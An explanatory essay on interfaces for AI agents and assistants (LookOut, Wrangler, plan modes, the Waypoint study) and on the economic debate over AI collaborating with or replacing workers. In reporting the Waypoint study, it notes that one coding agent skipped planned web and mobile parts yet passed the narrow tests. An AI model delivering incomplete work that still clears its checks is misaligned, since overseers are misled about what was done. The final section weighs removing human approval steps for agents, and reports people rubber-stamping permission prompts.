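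LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an action is worth 4 if the user wants it and −6 if not, and a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts. The probability that the user wants the action is p.

- Acting is worth 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6.
- Asking is worth 4p − 1. The interruption always costs 1, and the user gets the 4 only after answering yes.
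- Doing nothing is worth 0.

| p | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5 | −0.6 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.6 | 0 | Act |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 4p − 1 is above 0, which means p is above 0.25. Acting is better than asking when 10p − 6 is greater than 4p − 1, which means p is above about 0.83. The software should therefore ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.83.

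If an unwanted action has a value of −20 instead of −6, acting is worth 24p − 20 and is better than asking only when p is above 0.95. The lower threshold stays at 0.25, because a question never leads to an unwanted action if the user answers it correctly. The software should therefore ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.95, instead of between 0.25 and 0.83.

A more annoying question has the opposite effect. If the penalty is again 6 for an error but 2.4 for a question, the two thresholds meet at 0.6, and asking is no longer best at any probability.

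Horvitz expected these values to change with the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and less disruptive on a large screen that has room for it. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves. It also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because he had found that people spent longer reading those before they turned to the calendar. When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

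The calculation depends on good estimates of p and of the costs, and it assumes that the user reads the question. If the user says yes to everything, asking leads to the same action but adds an interruption, so it is worth 10p − 7, which is always less than acting without asking.

Horvitz only partly answers Shneiderman's worry about predictability, because LookOut might offer an appointment for one email and offer nothing for another that looks similar to the user. Users could hover over an icon to see what LookOut would do, or switch it to a manual mode. But Horvitz reports no test of whether people scheduled meetings better with LookOut than without it.

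### Editing the same thing

LookOut mostly computed its guess out of the user's view and then presented the result. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wants the person and the software to build the result together. *Agency plus Automation* (Heer, 2019) proposes "shared representations" of a task, which a person can read and edit and software can analyse and extend.

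One of the systems he helped to build, Wrangler, cleans up messy tables of data. Its shared representation is a script made of about a dozen kinds of operation, such as "split", "fill" and "delete". It works like this:

1. The user selects something in the table, such as a column or part of the text in a cell.
2. The software works out which operations could apply to that selection, and ranks them.
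3. The user clicks on a suggestion and sees a preview of what it would do to the table.
4. The user accepts the suggestion, adjusts it or ignores it. Each accepted operation becomes a line in the script, which the user can export and run on a much larger table.

Heer (2018) reports in the slides *Agency + Automation* that Wrangler's suggestions helped most with reshaping operations such as "fold", while people did better at tasks such as writing an arbitrary formula. If a table has one row for each country and separate columns for boys and girls, "fold" gives each country one row for boys and another for girls. Many people would struggle to describe that change, but they can recognise it in a preview.

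People can only share a representation if they can read it. In *Predictive Interaction for Data Transformation*, Heer, Hellerstein and Kandel describe a later commercial version in which a user highlights a word in one row and the software suggests rules for extracting similar words from the others. The first prototype displayed these rules as regular expressions, a compact notation that programmers use for patterns in text. Even experienced programmers had trouble choosing between the rules quickly, so the designers replaced the notation with one that was easier to read.

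Who seems to start the interaction also matters. *Proactive Wrangling* (Guo, Kandel and colleagues, 2011) added suggestions that appeared before the user had selected anything. These covered 53% of the steps in ideal scripts written by hand, and in those cases the top suggestion was the best one 77% of the time. Many users ignored them and said they wanted to stay in control, but they did not object when suggestions from the same model appeared among the responses to their own selections. Suggestions seem to impose less of the burden Horvitz described when they appear to follow from the user's own action.

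Wrangler's approach depends on a small set of operations that always do the same thing. Such a set exists for cleaning data tables but not for planning a holiday. Language models let designers extend the approach to tasks like holiday planning by writing the plan in ordinary sentences, though an agent can carry out the same sentence in many different ways.

### Forms in use in 2025 and 2026

Current AI products combine several kinds of interface, and a single coding agent may use most of them within an hour.

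| Form | What the user sees | What the user can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A conversation | Anything, but only by asking | After each reply |
| Suggestions in the work | A proposed change in the document, code or table | Accept, edit or ignore it | Before it takes effect |
| Editable plan | The steps an agent intends to take | The steps, and sometimes the assumptions and tests | Before the agent starts, and in some systems while it works |
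| Permission request | One action the agent is about to take | Allow, refuse or sometimes edit it | Just before the action |
| Interface generated on demand | Controls made for this request | The settings directly, and the controls by asking | During use |

Users can request anything in a chat, but they can't point to the part of a reply they mean. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents. One had received a reply with several numbered lists that each started at 1, so "change number 3" was ambiguous. Another struggled with hundreds of lines of text in a terminal. To correct one detail in a chat, the user has to describe where it is, then check whether the new reply has changed anything else.

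Suggestions avoid this problem when they appear in the work itself, where they would apply. Code editors propose the next few lines as a programmer types. Alteryx's *Overview of Predictive Transformation* describes a method for data tools much like Wrangler's. If a user selects the first three characters in a cell, the software may offer to remove the rows that contain them or to keep only those rows, and it highlights the matching values in the table. The user can judge each suggestion at a glance, but has to stay and do the work.

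Editable plans suit people who want to hand a task to an agent and step away. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the code and then drafts a list of the files it would change and how. The user can ask for revisions, and in some tools edit the plan directly, before the agent changes anything. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a research system from Microsoft, gives several reasons for the user and agent to plan together: the user may know something the agent doesn't, may be better at planning, and may not need to watch as closely afterwards. The plan on the screen differs from the one the agent uses internally, so the software has to translate every edit.

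How a person edits a plan affects what else in it may change. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) treats a plan as a graph of linked steps. If the user moves or deletes a step by hand, the software makes exactly that change. If the user comments on the whole plan, the AI planner rewrites it and may alter any step. If the user selects some steps before commenting, the planner rewrites only those and joins them to the rest. This last method is more predictable than a general comment and takes less work than editing by hand.

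Some systems let users revise an agent's plan both before it starts and while it is running. *Plover* (2026) describes one such system, in which an agent operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Its interface marks each plan as a draft, a proposal or locked, and turns the agent's clicks and keystrokes into a feed of short descriptions.

Felder and colleagues built their own system, Waypoint, to make plans easier to question. It lists the plan's assumptions and decisions separately, with the evidence for each assumption and the alternatives the agent rejected for each decision. It adds a checklist of tests for the finished work. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test. The agent then revises the plan and starts work only when the developer accepts it.

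A study compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with a plan mode, and agents then carried out all 32 plans.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
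| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Developers' requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers using Waypoint felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, so some of the extra willingness may come from the presentation. The last row is only suggestive, because the developers asked for different things in the two conditions and Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the list. Every finished feature passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 that agents built without a plan. But the tests were narrow, and one agent working from an ordinary plan passed them despite skipping the web and mobile parts it had planned.

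The developers left 56 comments in Waypoint and edited the text directly only twice. They could see the text and change it themselves, but they mostly preferred to tell the agent what was wrong with it.

Permission requests apply Horvitz's option of asking the user, but they usually follow a fixed rule instead of a calculation. A coding agent may stop before it runs a command, show the command, and let the user allow it once, allow all similar commands, or refuse. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a system that also lets the user edit the agent's work. If the agent has drafted an email, the user can rewrite part of it and give a reason before the agent continues. These requests depend on the user's attention, which can lapse. One of the interviewed developers said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

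Interfaces generated on demand bring back direct manipulation. Assistants such as Claude and Gemini can write a small program in response to a request. Someone comparing mortgages might get sliders for the interest rate and the length of the loan, and watch the monthly payment change as they drag them. This eases the trade-off between close fit and generality, because a general assistant can build an interface suited to a task that comes up only once. But the model also writes the formula behind the sliders. If the formula leaves out a fee, every payment shown will be too low, and the sliders will still respond smoothly.

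### What the two positions imply now

By Shneiderman's criteria, suggestions with a preview do best, because the user sees the actual change and can reject or undo it. A plan is visible and easy to revise, but it is only a forecast of what the agent will do. He would probably want the interface to show the work as it changes, next to the relevant step of the plan, so that the user could notice when the agent left out the mobile version. His criterion of reversibility also suggests that an agent could edit files without asking, since a programmer can restore an old version, but should ask before sending an email or making a payment, which nobody can reliably take back.

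His condition for responsibility is harder to meet. He thought people could answer for a result because they could predict it. Five of the ten people Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to check the code later. They had formally approved the work without the understanding he thought would make them responsible for it.

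Maes's argument counts against any interface that takes as much attention as it saves. Waypoint more than doubled the time developers spent on review, which may be worthwhile for a large or risky change but not for a small one. One participant would use it for a new feature but return to the ordinary plan mode for a small bug. Horvitz's calculation also supports this choice, because more questions are justified when a mistake would be serious.

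But her defence of delegation covered tasks where mistakes do little harm, which excludes agents that can delete records or spend money. She was also arguing on behalf of people with no training, most of whom would not understand a list of files to change. They would need a plan that shows what the agent will delete, send or buy, and which of those actions they can undo.

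## The case for building AI to collaborate, and the labour evidence

A pilot's or a surgeon's mistake can kill people, so Maes's defence of delegation does not cover their work. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika argue that AI for such work should collaborate with the expert, at least until it can do the job almost flawlessly.

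### Tools that replace expertise and tools that need it

Autor and Manyika divide tools into two groups. An automation tool works without supervision and makes the user's skill unnecessary. A driver with an automatic gearbox, for example, doesn't need to know how to use a clutch. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope or a chainsaw, is useless or dangerous to someone without the relevant skill. Many products contain both. A modern car changes gear by itself, but its blind-spot monitor assists the driver. AI can serve either purpose, but in their view it can't serve both at once in the same task, so designers have to choose.

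Autor and Manyika's central claim is that a failed automation tool also makes a bad collaboration tool. They compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is not a first step toward jumping the whole way. People who design software to do a whole task have little reason to let it discuss the task with an expert. If the software is right only most of the time, an expert has to catch its errors but can only accept or reject each answer. Two doctors who disagree can work out where they differ, and may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had considered, but a doctor can't do this with a score on a screen.

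This is too strong as a general rule. A program designed to replace translators can still give a translator a useful first draft, because the translator can compare it with the original and change any word. Whether the expert can inspect and change the output seems to matter more than what the designers intended.

Autor and Manyika also argue that an AI that makes too many mistakes to work alone can still help a person who checks its work. No airline would let an AI work alone if it named the right fault in an aircraft only 70% of the time. But suppose a mechanic needs 60 minutes to find a fault unaided and 5 minutes to check the AI's suggestion. If the mechanic checks every suggestion and starts from scratch when it is wrong, the average time is 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 minutes, and the mechanic still finds every fault.

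If a check takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 68 minutes, and the mechanic would be faster without the AI. In this example the AI saves time only if a check takes less than 42 minutes, 70% of the time the mechanic needs alone. The mechanic also has to recognise the wrong suggestions. Autor and Manyika acknowledge that checking everything can cancel the time saved, and that novices struggle to spot errors. Their comparison of AI to a stethoscope makes this problem easy to miss, because a stethoscope gives the doctor a sound to interpret, whereas a language model usually offers a conclusion. An imperfect AI is therefore a good collaborator only where people can check its suggestions quickly and reliably, which depends partly on the interface.

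### Air France 447 and the head-up display

Their main example of a bad handover is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, a fairly routine fault that usually passes. The autopilot could not fly without airspeed data, so it switched off, as designed, and left the pilots in control.

The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand. They were startled and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages, along with inconsistent information. They stalled the plane, so its wings no longer produced enough lift, and it fell at 10,000 feet a minute. Autor and Manyika quote David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, who points out that the aircraft was working. The crew could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level, but they couldn't make sense of the situation.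 The accident report described a "total loss of cognitive control".

Autor and Manyika blame the autopilot's design, because the autopilot did all the flying while it was easy and gave no useful help once it became hard. They also blame the pilots' lack of practice, which the autopilot had helped to cause.

Autor and Manyika contrast it with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Without the display, a pilot reads several instruments and combines them mentally. The display combines them into a single symbol that shows where the plane is going. This narrows the gulf of evaluation in the same way as the display that shows how fast the water in a tank is rising. The pilot keeps flying throughout, so if the display fails during a landing, nobody has to take over suddenly. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots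 land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane.

The example is persuasive about handovers, but it doesn't show that the display is safer than automation overall. Pilots use the display mainly for landings and for take-offs in poor visibility, while Flight 447 got into trouble at high altitude. A display connected to the same frozen sensors would also have lacked a reliable airspeed. Autor and Manyika give no figures for the landings, and airlines may use automatic landing in worse weather. A full comparison would also have to count the accidents that autopilots prevent.

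Another possible remedy is for the autopilot to identify the failed sensor and show the pilots what angle to hold when it hands over control. This would improve the interface without changing the amount of automation, and it might have helped this crew more than a head-up display.

### A forecast that events have partly overtaken

In August 2025, Autor and Manyika wrote that AI would probably not be ready to move from collaboration to automation "in a meaningful sense for most of the next decade". About a year later, it has done so for some tasks. Vara's software now clears normal mammograms alone, and coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

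Autor and Manyika could reply that they were writing about whole jobs, and that radiologists still read the other mammograms. They did expect AI to do some diagnostic tasks alone, such as deciding which patients to see first. They also accept that collaboration is not better in itself, since people don't want to help operate a lift. Their reasoning therefore still holds, but faster progress shrinks the set of tasks it applies to. A hospital that buys a collaborative tool today may have good reason to replace it with an automatic one in two years.

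### Why companies might prefer replacement

Several economists think companies' incentives work against selling and buying collaborative tools, even if those tools are useful. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson begins with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. He argues that the goal of imitating humans has led researchers toward machines that replace people.

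Brynjolfsson's main concern is power. A radiologist who leaves a hospital takes her skill with her, so the hospital has to pay her enough to stay and has some reason to listen to her. Once the hospital can buy the same skill as software, it needs her less. He accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely. But people whose work nobody needed would have little leverage if those in control of the machines later decided to share less. The "trap" is a state in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

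Brynjolfsson also argues that automating existing work creates less value than inventing new things. If an engineer in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the value that economies have added since then comes from new goods and services. He uses "augmentation" for technology that lets people do new things, which is different from a better score in an experiment.

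Brynjolfsson gives each of three groups a reason to prefer replacement anyway:

- Researchers like to copy an existing human ability because they already know that it is possible and useful.
- Managers can swap a machine into one step of a process and measure the saving, without redesigning the rest.
- Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

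The tax gap is easy to document, but it is much harder to show how far it changes what developers build.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) develops the argument with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained worker exactly what to do. The Assistant takes a trained mechanic's photographs, data and notes, then asks questions and recommends tests. Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with too few experts.

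The Automator and the Assistant could run on the same AI model. They differ in what the person has to do, and much of that difference is in the interface. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the Automator to lower mechanics' pay, because airlines won't pay for skills they no longer need. The Assistant makes a mechanic's skill more useful, but it also lets beginners do work that previously only experienced mechanics could do. Only Liftoff helps workers without creating competition for others, because almost nobody does the new job yet.

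They generalise this into five types of technology. "Expertise" here means the specific know-how a task requires, which earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
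| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A sensor that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already doing the work |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises |

A better tool can lower pay because it increases output. If electricians install cables twice as fast and customers don't want many more cables, the price of the work falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Many of the tools that computer scientists praise for extending human thinking would not meet this standard.

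Acemoglu and colleagues explain the shortage of such technology partly through bargaining. Suppose a company produces goods worth $100 million a year, of which workers receive $60 million and owners $40 million. The company then adopts an AI system that makes more mistakes and reduces output to $90 million, but workers and software together now cost only $40 million. The owners receive $50 million, which is $10 million more than before, even though the company produces $10 million less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

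Developers have their own incentives to automate. The leading AI companies know how to sell automation to businesses, and start-ups build products that those companies might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an "ideological vision" among computer scientists, who treat machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal.

However, they call their view that firms are neglecting such tools an "informal assessment", and they consider that the tools may simply be less profitable. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version (working paper 34854), they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". One of their real examples is a Schneider Electric assistant that drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers to correct. It reportedly halved the time needed for a report, but they have no data on its effect on wages.

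Some economists who want to steer AI toward helping workers don't expect this to work forever. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, which draws on research with Joseph Stiglitz, recommends this approach for the near term, but favours phasing work out and distributing income in other ways if machines can eventually do almost all work for less than it costs a person to live.

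### White-box agents

These economists describe what they want AI to do for workers but give few details of how to build it. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan propose a programme of technical research.

They want developers to build "white-box agents", which show the user their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work. Developers currently judge most agents by the final result. An agent's steps may be hidden, or so unlike the way a person would work that seeing them doesn't help. If the steps were visible and familiar, the user could correct a single step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole result. In the spreadsheet example, the user could restore the rows the agent wrongly filtered out before the error reached the totals.

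The main obstacle is a lack of records of how people work. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, and no sketches or abandoned versions, can produce a similar painting but can't take anyone through the stages of making one. Programming is an exception, because public code repositories preserve the changes programmers made along the way. Unger and Narayanan know of nothing comparable for law, medicine and many of the sciences.

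Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference with an imaginary world that has no open-source software. Coding agents there produce only compiled programs, which programmers can run but not easily understand or change. They think such agents would replace programmers, whereas agents that write readable code can amplify what programmers do. They believe most other professions are now in the position of those imaginary programmers.

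The thought experiment shows why a readable intermediate product matters, but readable code has not guaranteed programmers a role. Coding agents can write, test and revise code without anyone reading it. Readability makes collaboration possible, but people may still decide that collaborating isn't worth their time.

Unger and Narayanan report that companies such as Mercor and Meta are already collecting records of people at work, often to train agents that automate the work. Developers could use a recording of how a lawyer revises a contract to train an agent either to explain its revisions or to make them without the lawyer. Acemoglu and colleagues also worry about this, and want laws that give workers more control over how their expertise is used.

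Another technical problem is speed. If someone left the room for 20 minutes after every question, the other person would be delegating to them rather than talking with them. Unger and Narayanan want agents that respond fast enough for people to work with them in real time. Shneiderman wanted the same from displays. But a fast agent can produce steps faster than a person can read them, so it would need to answer quickly and still wait for the user at important points.

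Unger and Narayanan call their proposals tentative and report no tests of them. In the Waypoint study, showing developers an agent's assumptions and decisions lengthened their review without clearly improving their understanding, which is some reason for caution about white-box agents.

### When automation helps other workers

All these proposals assume that it matters whether designers set out to replace people or to help them. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply to Brynjolfsson that designers' intentions are a poor guide to the result, because a machine that replaces one worker's skill can make another worker's skill more valuable.

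The model has two tasks, and only some workers can do the first one well. In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 certified aircraft mechanics and 200 workers without certificates. Every job needs a diagnosis, which only the mechanics can do well, and a repair, which anyone can do. A mechanic who splits the day evenly between the two tasks produces work worth $500. The other 200 workers earn $400 a day elsewhere.

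Now an AI takes over the diagnosis. All 300 people can spend the whole day on repairs, which would be worth $1,000 per person. Separating diagnosis from repair wastes 20% of this, which leaves $800. The AI costs $360 per person, so $440 remains for pay.

| Daily pay | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each certified mechanic | Up to $500 | $440 |
| Each of the other workers | $400 | $440 |
| All 300 people | Up to $130,000 | $132,000 |

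The AI automates the mechanics' most valuable skill, yet most workers gain and total pay rises slightly. If there were only the 100 mechanics, their total pay would fall from as much as $50,000 to $44,000, and Brynjolfsson's trap would describe the result better. Even if employers didn't buy the AI, the option of buying it would weaken the mechanics' position in pay negotiations.

The good result depends on some generous assumptions. If the AI's owner raises the price from $360 to $400, the other workers gain nothing. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have enough market power to keep the benefit. In the model, output also rises from $50,000 to $240,000 a day without any fall in price. If customers want only slightly more repair work, most of the 200 newcomers won't find jobs there.

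Taxis are a real example. London drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made this skill available to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps and ride-hailing apps together let many more people drive for money. Agrawal and colleagues count about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018, and more than ten times as many people driving for Uber alone by 2023.

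Acemoglu and colleagues agree that ride-hailing opened the job to millions of people, but they don't call it pro-worker, because it turned drivers' scarce knowledge into a cheap commodity. The two groups disagree less about what happened than about how to weigh the established drivers' losses against the newcomers' gains. Opening a job to more people is a lasting benefit only if machines don't soon take over the rest of it. Driverless taxis may harm both established drivers and newcomers, since they automate the driving as well as the navigation.

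Agrawal and colleagues also point out that tools designed to help people can increase inequality. Personal computers, which came out of Engelbart's tradition of extending human abilities, made highly educated workers more productive but displaced many people who did routine clerical and bookkeeping work. A manager with a spreadsheet may no longer need a clerk, and a designer who studies only the manager's experience would miss that effect.

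This objection is strong against judging a tool's effect on labour by its interface or its maker's aims, but weaker against Brynjolfsson's point about power, because workers who depend on a company's AI to do their jobs may earn more and still be easy to replace.

### What AI patents reveal

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu argue that developers favour automation, and patents are one way to check this. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) report that automation dominates in a set of 24,758 AI patents. They say they classified the patents by whether each emphasised automation or human involvement, but the two earlier papers they cite for the analysis classified something else.

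Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, compared the 24,758 patents from 2015 to 2022 with 17,879 descriptions of work tasks. A language-processing program found the patent whose text was most similar to each task description. If the similarity was in the top tenth, the task counted as affected by AI. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected, which was 7 out of 17 for radiologists.

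This method matches patents to tasks on the same subject, but it can't distinguish inventions that would do a task from those that would help someone do it. For example, one task of MRI technologists matched a patent for detecting when a patient moves during a scan, an invention that could easily help the technologist. Septiandri and colleagues themselves concluded that some of the affected occupations, including neurologists and air traffic controllers, are "augmented rather than replaced".

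Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, used a smaller set of 3,237 patents. They sorted these by how later inventors cited them:

- A patent is "disruptive" if later patents tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on.
- A patent is "consolidating" if later patents tend to cite it together with that earlier work.

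They then used a language model to label tasks as mental or physical, predictable or unpredictable, and individual or collaborative, and checked the labels with 24 people. Consolidating patents matched predictable, physical and individual tasks much more often than chance would explain. Disruptive patents matched mental tasks more often. They also matched unpredictable and individual tasks more often, but these differences did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

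Constantinides and Quercia infer from this pattern that AI patents favour replacement, because machines can more easily take over predictable work that people do alone. That is a reasonable guess about which tasks are at risk, but it isn't based on a count of patents that automate work. A radiologist reads most scans alone, and a tool that marks suspicious areas would match that task as well as a tool that replaces the radiologist.

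The data have other limits. Kim and colleagues left out patents from 2020 onwards because these had not had time to collect citations, so their results predate ChatGPT. They also did not test whether anyone lost a job. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that keyword searches for AI patents can miss relevant inventions and include irrelevant ones. These patents are weak evidence that developers favour automation, though that may well be true.

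### How people use AI, and who gets hired

The same model can automate a task for one person and assist another, so records of how people use it bear more directly on the question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts a conversation as automation if the user mostly hands over the task, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with the model, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, about half of the conversations in its chat app were automation, compared with 77% of those from businesses that had connected Claude to their own software.

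Businesses usually connect a model to their software because they already want to automate something. That may explain the whole difference, so the difference may not show that a chat window encourages people to collaborate. The records also don't cover what happened after the conversation, when someone who asked for a complete draft may have spent hours rewriting it.

Employment data measure the outcome the economists care about. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap between groups can arise just from employers hiring fewer beginners, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

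The type of use seems to matter. In an earlier study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the same economists used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mainly automated tasks with AI from those where they mainly worked with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second, as advocates of collaborative AI would predict. However, the occupations also differ in how predictable the work is, how much training it needs and how demand for it has changed. Employers may have cut hiring where the work was easy to automate, regardless of the interface.

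Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. This is compatible with the evidence of a larger effect, since AI could affect beginners in a few occupations without changing hiring across a whole country.

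None of these studies isolates the effect of interface design. The patent studies compare descriptions of inventions and tasks, and the employment studies compare occupations. To isolate it, researchers would have to hold the AI model and the job constant. An airline could give some randomly chosen maintenance stations an interface that issues instructions, like the Automator's, and give the others one that first prompts the mechanic for a diagnosis, like the Assistant's. If both used the same model, later differences in hiring, pay and training would be evidence about the interface. The airline would have to run both long enough to change whom it hires, which could take years, and the model would probably improve several times before the trial ended.

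## The case for letting AI replace people at a task

Autor and Manyika would let a machine take over dangerous work once it is almost flawless. Others would hand work over much sooner. Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI, gave its purpose as "the full automation of the economy" in its launch announcement, quoted in *You Better Mechanize*. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that the choice between agents that do whole jobs and tools that assist people is a false one, because the agents will prevail.

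The case for replacement consists of several arguments, and someone can accept one without the others. For example, a hospital manager may want software to read mammograms on its own because it makes fewer mistakes, and have no opinion about the future of wages.

### Overruling a better machine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. Earlier medical models typically took in all of a patient's symptoms, scans and laboratory results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers arrive.

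EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. As Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, they were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this difficult. The cases were also simulated, so the scores don't show whether real patients would have recovered more often. The study measured A and H, but not T, the score of a physician who uses the AI.

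Advocates of replacement expect a person and an AI together (T) to be right less often than the AI alone (A), and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A doctor reviews every answer, overrules a share *r* of the correct ones, and corrects a share *f* of the wrong ones. Together they are right in a share *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if *f* > *r* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

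If the doctor wrongly overrules just 5% of the correct answers, the requirement looks like this:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of its errors the doctor must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

In the last row, the doctor changes about five correct answers in every hundred to wrong ones and has only one wrong answer to correct. The doctor is no less skilled here than in the first row.

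Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, explain why experts overrule correct answers. An expert's judgement varies with mood, illness and forgetfulness, while a model treats similar cases alike. Some of this variation is useful, because the expert has spotted something unusual about the case, but the rest is noise. Since the 1950s, researchers have found many tasks where even simple statistical models outperform experts, including the experts who trained them.

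A doctor with more information than the model could still do better than the odds in the table. In a separate emergency-room study, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers gave the model written profiles and patient histories. A doctor at the bedside can also see that the patient is struggling to breathe. A doctor who overruled the model only because of such observations would rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

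But doctors also overrule an AI because they favor their own theory. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model's suggestion, which was correct, was that a history of lupus explained the symptoms. A team with the power to overrule the model might well have stuck to its own explanation. One case can't show how often people make this mistake, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply combining a person with an AI often produces worse results than the stronger of the two would alone.

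### The cost of waiting for a person

Replacement can also be attractive when the person makes no mistakes. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but robots that need no help could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present.

The delay from human checking matters more as machines get faster. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to do a task and a person takes 30 minutes to check the result, for a total of 90. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 36 minutes, so the work gets done only 2.5 times as fast. Even if the agent finished instantly, the work would get done only three times as fast, because checking would still take 30 minutes.

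A company with a thousand of the faster agents would need 5,000 checkers. The agents would finish 80,000 tasks in an eight-hour day, and one person can check 16 in that time.

Waiting for human approval could also slow scientific research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would separate rival hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment, interpreted the results, updated the probability of each hypothesis and repeated the cycle. King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on a single problem, without fatigue. If a person had to approve every round, the AI scientists could progress only during that person's working hours. Removing the approval step would not shorten the time that yeast takes to grow, however.

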